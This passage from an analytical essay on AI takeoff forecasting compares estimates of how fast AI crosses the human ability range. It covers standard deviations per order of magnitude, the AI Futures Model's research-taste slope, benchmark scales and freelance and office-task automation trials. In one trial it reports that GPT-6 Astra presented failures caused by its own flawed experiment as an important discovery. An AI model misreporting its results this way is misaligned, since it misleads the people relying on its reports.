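Greenblatt also gets 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2,400 to 4,000. He equates this with going from about the 1,000th-best human to somewhat better than the best, a gain of 1.9 SDs for a little less than three times the computing. He suspects that the result is too high because it comes from a single run, and KataGo's training record supports his suspicion. KataGo gained an average of 260 Elo per doubling of computing. At that rate, a 1,600-point rise takes about 1.9 OOMs, which is close to 1 SD per OOM. With this correction, the Go estimate agrees with the one from exams, and only the brain comparison still suggests a much higher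 figure.

### Rank and standard deviations

Greenblatt also considered a second scale, on which each OOM improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best. This scale is easier to picture, but it gives very different results beyond the best human.

In a profession of 2 million people, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th on a normal curve. At 2 SDs the rank is about 50,000th, at 3 SDs 2,700th and at 4 SDs 63rd. Someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best of the 2 million. For higher levels, Greenblatt imagines many Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals. Someone at 6 SDs would be the best across 500 Earths, and someone at 7 SDs the best across 400,000.

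Each additional SD therefore improves rank by a larger factor than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 SDs improves it about sevenfold, and going from 3 to 4 SDs about 43-fold. The table shows the effect on an AI that starts 1 SD above the median.

| Extra effective compute | At 1.2 SDs per OOM | At 20-fold rank per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 317,000th | 317,000th |
| 1 OOM | 28,000th | 16,000th |
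| 2 OOMs | 670th | 790th |
| 3 OOMs | 4th | 40th |
| 4 OOMs | Best on 150 Earths | 2nd |
| 5 OOMs | Best on 390,000 Earths | Best on 10 Earths |

The scales roughly agree for the first 2 orders of magnitude and then diverge quickly. Greenblatt thinks the SD scale is probably too fast near the top of the human range, judging by how long AI has taken to cross it in the past, and that rank may be more accurate there. Above the human range, he thinks rank is too slow and prefers SDs.

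He again argues from Go. He supposes that developers spent 10²⁵ FLOP on the best Go program they could build, which would put it 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. He is confident that this program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. But on the rank scale, at 20-fold per OOM, a program 7 OOMs past the best human would match the best player from about 1.3 billion Earths. The example therefore counts clearly against the rank scale only if the true distance is nearer 3 OOMs than 8.

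### The AI Futures Model's milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds a similar ruler into a full simulation of AI progress. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically. Its model treats coding separately from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It has five main milestones:

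- An **automated coder** can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** can also match the company's best human researcher in research taste.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median one.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
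- **Artificial superintelligence** is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To define a unit for "twice as far," the AI Futures Project imagines another set of Earths on which the process that produced a company's human researchers repeats without limit. The forecaster finds the percentage of the resulting researchers that the AI would beat, then uses a normal curve to convert that percentage to a number of standard deviations above the median.

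The model puts the best researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best of 1,000, which is 3.1 SDs above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher is another two such distances further up:

3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3 SDs

On a normal curve, about one person in 10²⁰ is that far above the median. Far fewer than 10²⁰ people have ever lived, so the percentile comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

The choice of population also matters. If only very able people enter a profession, its median member is already close to the best, so a threshold of twice the distance between them is easier to reach. The model's definition of artificial superintelligence avoids this by using the median of everyone who took the SAT, as they would perform if they had all trained for the job.

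### From taste to faster progress

The model converts SDs into research progress by assuming that the best researcher's choice of experiments is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's, and that each SD multiplies the value by the same factor. In the model, the best researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, so the factor is about 1.53 (1.53^3.1 ≈ 3.7).

The simulation then runs in a loop. As effective compute grows, the AI's research taste improves, and the AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse. The company's taste is the average taste of its remaining researchers, human or AI. Better taste makes the company's experiments more valuable, which improves its software and raises effective compute further.

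Whether the loop speeds up by itself depends on two rates. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, each doubling of effective compute gave 0.248 doublings of research taste in the December 2025 version. But ideas get harder to find as software improves, so research effort has to grow by 0.315 doublings for each doubling of software efficiency just to keep progress steady. Taste alone therefore falls short. If nothing else improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last:

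2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The uncertainty is large. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, each doubling is faster than the one before. Takeoff can be quick even in the other simulations, because the model also includes growth in computing and further automation of coding.

### The research taste slope

The research taste slope is the parameter that controls how fast AI's research taste improves. According to the AI Futures Project, it comes from historical data on how quickly AI moved through the human range on "a variety of metrics". The model's announcement doesn't list these metrics, so they may or may not include chess, Go or other games. Either way, the estimate applies AI's rate of progress on things people could measure to a skill that was very hard to measure. Davidson made the same kind of inference from Go.

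Lifland set the slope at 2.1, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo chose 3.0. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked why their forecasts differed, Lifland replied for the project that the slope is by far the most important parameter for takeoff. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI goes from automated coder to artificial superintelligence in one year. Changing only the slope to 2.1 lengthens this to 1.75 years.

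*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised several of these numbers in August. Lifland raised his slope to 2.3 because he concluded from P-Zero Research's unpublished evaluation of research taste that AI was improving faster. He also raised his estimate of the value of the best researcher's choices from 3.7 to 4 times the median. Kokotajlo kept his slope at 3.0, and Brendan Halstead, giving his own estimates for the first time, chose 2.69.

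These slopes are in the model's own units, but the December figures can be used to convert them to SDs. If each doubling of effective compute gives 0.248 doublings of taste, an OOM of effective compute multiplies the value of the AI's choices by 10^0.248, or about 1.77. Each SD multiplies that value by 1.53, so an OOM is worth roughly 1.35 SDs. The last two columns of the table extend this calculation to the newer settings, assuming that Lifland's slope was already 2.1 in December and that nothing else in the model differs.

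| Settings | Slope | Best researcher's value relative to the median | SDs per OOM | Length of each doubling, from taste alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 1.35 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.5 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 1.7 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3.0 | 4 times | 1.9 | 11% shorter |

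The seemingly small disagreement between 1.5 and 1.9 SDs per OOM matters so much for takeoff because the forecasters' slopes fall on both sides of the point where better taste alone becomes enough to speed up progress.

Lifland's original estimate of 1.35 SDs per OOM is close to Greenblatt's 1.2, but the two aren't fully independent, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's essay and both men looked at how quickly AI had improved relative to people. At Lifland's rate, going from the median researcher to the best takes 2.3 OOMs. Reaching a superintelligent AI researcher takes another 4.6, which is more than Davidson's best guess for the gap from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating 100%. At Kokotajlo's 1.9, the two steps take 1.6 and 3.2 OOMs.

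The August version also accounts for the time developers need to train a new AI before they can benefit from better software. The earlier version had ignored this delay, and the AI Futures Project found that including it makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

A forecaster can avoid the slope by using a simpler model that forecasts less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a group that evaluates AI systems, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't treat research taste separately, so it can forecast when AI will do most AI research but not how fast progress will be after that. METR acknowledges that takeoff could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

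### Are abilities normally distributed?

Greenblatt assumes that ability within a profession follows a normal curve, but output usually doesn't. Its upper tail fell off exponentially in most of Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's samples. If ability had such a tail, every tenfold improvement in rank would be an equal step in ability, and rank would be the natural scale. This gives some support to Greenblatt's view that rank works better near the top of the human range. The support is limited because small differences in several skills can multiply into large differences in output.

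The AI Futures Model derives its SDs from percentiles, so human scores form a normal curve whatever the distribution of the underlying abilities. Makers of IQ tests use the same method. But the model also has to assume that AI gains the same number of SDs from every OOM and that every SD multiplies the value of research by the same amount, and neither assumption follows from how the SDs are defined.

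### Does an SD mean the same thing at the top?

As with IQ scores, equal steps in SDs may not be equal steps in skill. Going from the median to 1 SD means overtaking a third of the population, while going from 3 to 4 SDs means overtaking about one person in 760.

SDs from different groups aren't interchangeable either. Greenblatt measured AI's gains against people who take exams such as the SAT, but applied the result to professions. People in a profession have usually passed exams and interviews to get there, so they probably vary less. If they vary half as much as exam takers, a gain of 1 SD on the exam equals 2 SDs in the profession. Greenblatt concedes that his method is messy here, but doubts this changes the result much compared with the other sources of error.

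A researcher who examined the AI Futures Model after talking to its developers raised another problem with the top of the scale. The model averages taste across a company, so one excellent researcher in 300 barely changes the result. But that person may set the direction for everyone else and contribute far more than their share. The developers replied that they had planned to replace the average with something better but hadn't got to it. They considered a fully realistic version too complicated because it would need a computing budget for each researcher.

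### Nine standard deviations

The same researcher questioned what the model implies for an AI 9 SDs above the human median. The best researcher, at about 3 SDs, makes choices worth 3.7 times the median. If the pattern continues, an AI at 9 SDs makes choices worth 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median. The researcher who raised the question had no idea whether anyone could find research ideas that much better.

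Because the calculation cubes a number, small errors in that number grow. With the August settings, the result rises from 50 to 64 for Lifland and Kokotajlo and to 82 for Halstead. The assumption that the pattern continues above the best human matters even more. If the same improvement took two SDs above that point instead of one, the AI's choices would be worth about 14 times the median. If returns stopped completely there, they would be worth 3.7 times the median.

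The developers reply that the model includes a limit on research taste, so the value of research grows more slowly than exponentially in practice, and the exponential is a good approximation only around the human range. This reasonably answers the worry that taste would grow forever. But the value at 9 SDs then depends on where the developers set the limit, and nobody has observed a researcher anywhere near that limit.

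Greenblatt is similarly unsure. He thinks the best researcher at an AI company is much better than the median one, which suggests that returns don't shrink immediately above the best human. But he thinks they could plausibly shrink sharply just beyond the human range. He also guesses that the human range ends around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, below the level of a superintelligent AI researcher.

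The cause of human differences matters here too. In the earlier example of harmful mutations, people had 100 on average, with an SD of 10. Someone with none would be 10 SDs above average, and nobody could be higher. An AI could improve beyond that point, but only in ways that people don't differ from each other, so the human SD would no longer be a natural unit for its progress.

Another commenter doubted that research taste is a general capacity. On this view, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from seeing which experiments work, and these go out of date as the field moves on. A very capable AI would have to keep running experiments to maintain its taste, so the number it could run would limit its taste. The model instead makes taste depend only on effective compute.

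### A survey of 12 people

The developers have some evidence that each SD is equally valuable within the human range. They asked 12 people how much better researchers at different levels are, then compared the improvement per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the improvement per SD from the median to the top. The ratio of the first to the second should be 1 if every SD multiplies research value by the same factor. The median ratio was 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a population of 100, so the respondents saw little sign of diminishing returns near the top of the human range.

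The developers advise taking these results "with a huge grain of salt". Respondents gave impressions of their field rather than measurements, and they might all have the same misconceptions about what makes a researcher successful, which asking 1,200 people wouldn't fix. This is probably a bigger concern than sampling error, though twelve answers leave a fair amount of it. Even if the ratio were 0.95 and every SD above the best researcher were worth that much less, the value at 9 SDs would only fall from 50 to about 40. The survey also covers only the first 3 of the 9 SDs.

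Direct tests of research taste would be better evidence, and the first are now appearing. According to Halstead in the AI Futures Project's August update, preliminary results from P-Zero Research show Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans. The tasks had verifiable answers, so they may leave out the parts of taste that are hardest to judge, such as choosing a direction that proves useful only years later. But repeated tests of this kind could show how many SDs each new model gains, at least until AI passes the best human and can no longer be compared with a human of equal ability.

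### From research taste to everything else

The AI Futures Model also measures general ability in median-to-best distances. One parameter sets how many of these distances an AI must advance, after matching the best researcher, before it matches top experts at virtually everything. The developers call this translation from AI research to other abilities very rough. It assumes that an AI can handle the rest of cognitive work, including medicine, law and a plumber's decisions, once its research taste is high enough.

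This assumption became more important in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The group also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%.

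Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the new evidence supports only the first of these forecasts. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that is superhuman at research would soon match experts in other fields. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI research will be automated early, but argue that AI will then have to wait for data from fields where it is slow to collect. Tadepalli finds this argument plausible but isn't sure of it. If it is right, an AI could be many SDs above the best researcher and still be unable to do a large part of the world's cognitive work.

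## How quickly have general-purpose AI systems crossed the human range?

People and language models now take many of the same tests, so forecasters no longer have to rely on games to see how long AI takes to go from ordinary to expert performance. These tests cover far more skills than Go does, but still only part of the work people are paid to do.

### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show the whole climb. Early models all score near zero, and a few years later new ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the scores under this rule:

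expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit better should score 73%. Even if two models never took the same test, they can be compared through other models that took both of their tests, much as Elo ratings link weak players to strong ones. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

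The original scale sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and GPT-5 scores about 2.6. That score is hard to interpret in human terms, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

| Human group | Capability | AI at about that level | When AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
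| Average person | 0.55 | Models from around the release of ChatGPT | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | None up to GPT-5 | |
| Top performer | 4.53 | None up to GPT-5 | Forecast for October 2027 |

Most of the average people are crowd workers. The skilled generalists typically have a PhD, or are working towards one, and answer questions from outside their field, while the domain experts answer questions from their own.

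### Crossing times

By these dates, AI took a little over a year to go from the level of an average person to that of a skilled generalist, and about another year to reach that of a domain expert. The two steps together took between two and three years, compared with decades in chess and Go.

The first model to pass a mark may be well above it, so the dates depend partly on when companies happened to release models. The overall trend gives a longer time. According to *A Rosetta Stone*, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67:

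(2.54 − 0.55) ÷ 0.55 = 3.6 years

The date for skilled generalists is the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone* gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, already above the skilled generalists' 1.54. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lab's fit changes the models' scores somewhat (GPT-5 rises from 2.65 to 2.81). But if GPT-4 was the first to match skilled generalists, AI took only a few months to go from the average person's level to theirs, and then two years to reach the experts'.

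The distance from domain expert to top performer is 1.99 units, the same as from average person to domain expert. The lab forecasts that AI will cover it by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This looks somewhat early. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 16 points above GPT-5. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to roughly 0.7 to 0.8 units on the lab's scale, so 16 points is about 0.6 units in 13 months, close to the old trend. This would put GPT-6 Astra at around 3.4, above the committee of experts but 1.1 units below the top performer. At the same pace, AI would reach the top performer in late 2028.

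Progress hasn't been steady, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress on three of four measures sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth, which uses unusual programming problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Crossing times from one period or one kind of test may therefore be a poor guide to others.

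### Converting the distances to OOMs

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their best models. But *A Rosetta Stone* had enough data on three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra training compute adds when the training method stays the same. Each OOM added 0.39 units on average, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 across the families. Dividing each distance by these numbers converts it to OOMs of effective compute.

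| Distance | Units | OOMs at the average rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person to skilled generalist | 0.99 | 2.6 | 2.2–3.6 |
| Skilled generalist to domain expert | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.2–3.6 |
| Domain expert to top performer | 1.99 | 5.1 | 4.3–7.2 |
| Average person to top performer | 3.98 | 10.3 | 8.6–14.4 |

As a check, dividing 0.55 units a year by 0.39 units per OOM gives 1.4 OOMs a year, which is between the 1.2 and 1.7 implied by Epoch AI's separate estimates for computing and software.

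These widths are much larger than the estimates from Go and brain size. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, the 5 OOMs from average person to domain expert would equal 6 SDs, and hardly any chemists are that much more intelligent than the average person. Chemists do better on chemistry tests mostly because they have studied for years, so the tests compare trained people with untrained ones, while brain size and IQ are meant to capture differences that remain among people with similar training. Comparing weak and strong workers in the same job would be more relevant to the gap between partial and full automation, but these groups don't allow that comparison.

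The top of the scale also rests on little data. Most of the lab's human groups have only two to four scores. The top-performer group has two, both 90%. One came from a leading player at working out where photographs were taken, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a later version, the lab reclassified the medallist as a domain expert. If one person's category can change this easily, the gap of 5 orders of magnitude between expert and top performer is little more than a guess.

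### Tests that are easy for people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got an orderly ranking of people only after it left 8 of the 38 benchmarks out of its main analysis. It wanted tests that people and AI find difficult in roughly the same order, and these were mostly technical and scientific. The tests it lists as easy for humans include common-sense questions, abstract puzzles and a test of predicting where a ball will land, on which three volunteers got every question right.

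With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person ranks above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. This happens because average people mostly took tests that are easy for people but were hard for AI, and the method measures difficulty largely by how well AI does. The skilled generalists mostly took difficult science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, they scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

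The absurd ranking is partly due to missing data, since no average people took the hardest tests. When the lab filled in plausible scores by hand, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person, though the average person still ranked higher than seemed right. But the benchmarks that cause the problem also show that AI doesn't gain skills in the same order as humans. Someone who can solve a graduate chemistry problem can almost certainly predict where a ball will land, but an AI that can solve the problem may not be able to. Removing the tests that show this most clearly makes the human range look like a single scale, when AI may be at different levels for different skills.

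### Four scales instead of one

In August 2026 the lab tried to fix this by giving every model and every group of people four abilities instead of one. It kept the human-easy tests and let the data determine which skills each benchmark draws on. Three of the resulting scales allow a useful comparison between people and the best AI:

- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models have passed every human group, with probabilities of 85 to 95%. On a chemistry test about hazardous knowledge, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in the field scored 43%.
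- **Agentic capabilities**, meaning long tasks that involve many steps. The best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist. If the trend continues, they will pass a committee of experts by mid-2027.
- **Fluid intelligence**, measured mainly with abstract puzzles. The best models were probably above the average person and around the level of a skilled generalist, but below experts. The trend reaches domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028.

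The fourth scale covers older question-and-answer tests. People lead on it, but only because nobody has run those tests on recent models.

The science result is less impressive than it sounds, because these tests reward remembering facts from across a whole field, which a model trained on much of the internet should be good at. Every model on that scale since 2023 scores above the human groups, including models that no one would have trusted to do a chemist's job.

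The other two results are fragile. The data cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and the average test-taker has about six scores. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill. Even so, 4 of its 10 runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, AI is about to pass every group on agentic work but is still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

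The puzzle result may already be out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model a few weeks later, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to two of the puzzle sets that define the scale. One puzzle set doesn't cover all of fluid reasoning, and developers may have trained specifically for puzzles of this kind. But the result suggests that AI can go from mediocre to nearly perfect on such tests within months.

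One reader of the lab's first version objected that average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab agreed that matching experts on closed questions doesn't mean AI can replace them. So evidence about the gap from partial to full automation has to come from actual work.

### Sudden surges or a rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the largest study of AI on ordinary work tasks. It examines whether AI goes very quickly from failing to succeeding at a group of tasks, like a wave, or improves gradually at nearly everything, like a tide. MIT FutureTech warned in its April announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), that sudden surges could catch workers by surprise.

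The researchers started with the US government's database of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select 6,648 where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They collected up to two realistic examples of each task, and five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

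Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. In mid-2024, the best models met the lowest of these standards, being usable without edits, on 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. In the third quarter of 2025, they met it on 70%.

The case for a tide rests mainly on task length. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's chance of success falls only slightly when a task takes a person ten times as long, for instance from 60% to 53%. In METR's earlier tests on software and research tasks, the same increase in length would lower a 60% chance to about 34%. When the decline is that steep, better AI suddenly makes a new group of longer tasks feasible, whereas with a shallow decline AI improves at short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues calculated that errors in workers' estimates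 of task length could explain the difference between the two results only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think it more likely that the kinds of tasks differ, because METR's mostly have a definite right answer.

The ratings can also be used to measure width within a task, since they include three standards of work. The natural unit for this is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. Moving from 27% to 60% is a gain of 1.4. From the study's figures on task length, the share of answers better than an average worker's was improving by about 0.47 log-odds a year:

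1.4 ÷ 0.47 = 3 years

So AI would take about three years to produce superior work as often as it now produces barely acceptable work, and one year to produce average-quality work that often.

Success rates varied less between occupations than one might expect, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, a difference of 0.8 log-odds. The best models were improving by 0.36 log-odds a year on the lowest standard, so this difference is equivalent to a little over two years of progress. But the repair tasks were ones a model can do in text, such as writing up a report, not diagnosing a strange noise in an engine. The screening removed most of the tasks where AI would have done worst. Each task also had to come with all the information it needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. As with Finnveden's benchmarks, these choices make the spread look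 smaller than it really is.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed at 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing may slow. But the newest models they studied were from 2025, before much of the recent progress.

### Whole projects and an employer's standard

AI does much worse when it has to deliver a whole project. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance jobs, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's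 work is at least as good as the paid professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5.) Stronger models have come out since.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took about eight months and amounts to 2.0 log-odds. At the pace of the MIT study, it would have taken more than five years. Progress on freelance projects therefore looks more like a wave than a tide so far, although some of the increase came from better software around the models, which helps them use tools and work in steps. Two results are also too few to establish a trend. The rise may have been sudden because one bad step can ruin a project, so gradual improvement in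 the steps can produce a sudden improvement in finished work. If a project has ten steps and AI does each correctly 80% of the time, it finishes about 11% of projects without an error. At 95% per step, it finishes 60%.

In the October round of tests based on its own staff's work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria an employee would have to meet. A manager would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

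The mistakes were mostly failures of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but drew a cluttered chart. Both did better at coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the criteria it meets may be the easy ones.

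*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One reason they all fell short is that Epoch AI had already removed a basic charting task, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt and the organisation now partly automates it. If testers drop each task that AI masters, AI will always fail all the tasks that remain. The trial is good evidence that AI still can't do some office work, but it can't be used to estimate what share.

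### Has AI reached the 20% mark?

In 2023, Davidson thought AI could readily perform less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The share is clearly higher now, but none of these studies measures it.

The answer depends heavily on how good the work has to be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that tasks like those in the MIT study account for half of all pay for cognitive work. Multiplying this share by the success rates gives 30% if the work only has to be usable and 25% if it has to be as good as an average worker's, both above 20%, but only 13.5% if it has to be better than an average worker's.

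Even the lowest of these figures may be too high, because a firm doesn't know in advance which answers are good. If it has to pay someone to check every one, much of the saving disappears. Less is lost when checking is quick, as when a bilingual colleague skims a translation, than when it means redoing the work. At an 80% success rate, the best models in the MIT study could handle only tasks that take a person up to about five minutes. Firms may need 95%, which models would reach in about 2031 for tasks of an hour and a half if the trend continues.

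The freelance result of 15.8% is hard to compare with 20% because it is a share of projects rather than of pay, and AI may be finishing the cheaper ones. The projects also lean towards design, video and 3D work, so the result probably understates what AI can do in programming or writing. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, which has the opposite effect, because Davidson also counts the thinking in a nurse's or plumber's job, where AI has mastered much less.

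AI probably hadn't reached the 20% mark by late 2026, though it may have for remote work alone. The main evidence that it hadn't is the Epoch AI trial, where the best models available failed at ordinary office tasks despite having tools and examples. This evidence isn't very strong, because of how few tasks the trial included and how Epoch AI chose them.

Better evidence would come from a random sample of tasks from the whole economy, weighted by pay. The testers wouldn't screen the tasks for suitability or drop those that AI masters. AI would have access to the same files, software and colleagues as an employee, and firms would get up to a year to reorganise around it, as Davidson's definition allows. The testers would compare the full cost of using AI, including checking and correcting its output, with what people earn for the same work. Records from firms that had spent a year seriously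 trying to hand work over to AI would be almost as useful.

### Width within skills and spread between them

The table puts these results in terms of the landscape picture, using the capability scale's rate of 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year.

| Distance | Kind | Years | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalist to committee of experts, agentic work | Width | 1 | 1.4 |
| Skilled generalist to top performer, fluid intelligence | Width | 2 | 2.8 |
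| Usable to superior, text tasks | Width | 3 | 4.2 |
| Legal to repair, text tasks | Spread | 2 | 2.8 |
| Expert level in scientific knowledge to expert level in fluid intelligence | Spread | 2 to 4 | 2.8–5.6 |

The range in the last row reflects the doubt about scientific knowledge. AI passed experts by 2023 on the lab's four-skill version, but not until 2025 on the single scale, which gives less weight to recall. Both widths from the four-skill version include forecasts, so they could change by a year or more.

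Spread is about as large as width in these data, even though researchers thought AI could reasonably attempt most of the tests. The MIT study is the only one where width is clearly larger, and it excluded tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to help. None of the studies covers the perception and quick decisions in physical jobs. Including these could hardly reduce the spread and would probably increase it a lot, while the widths would stay about the same.
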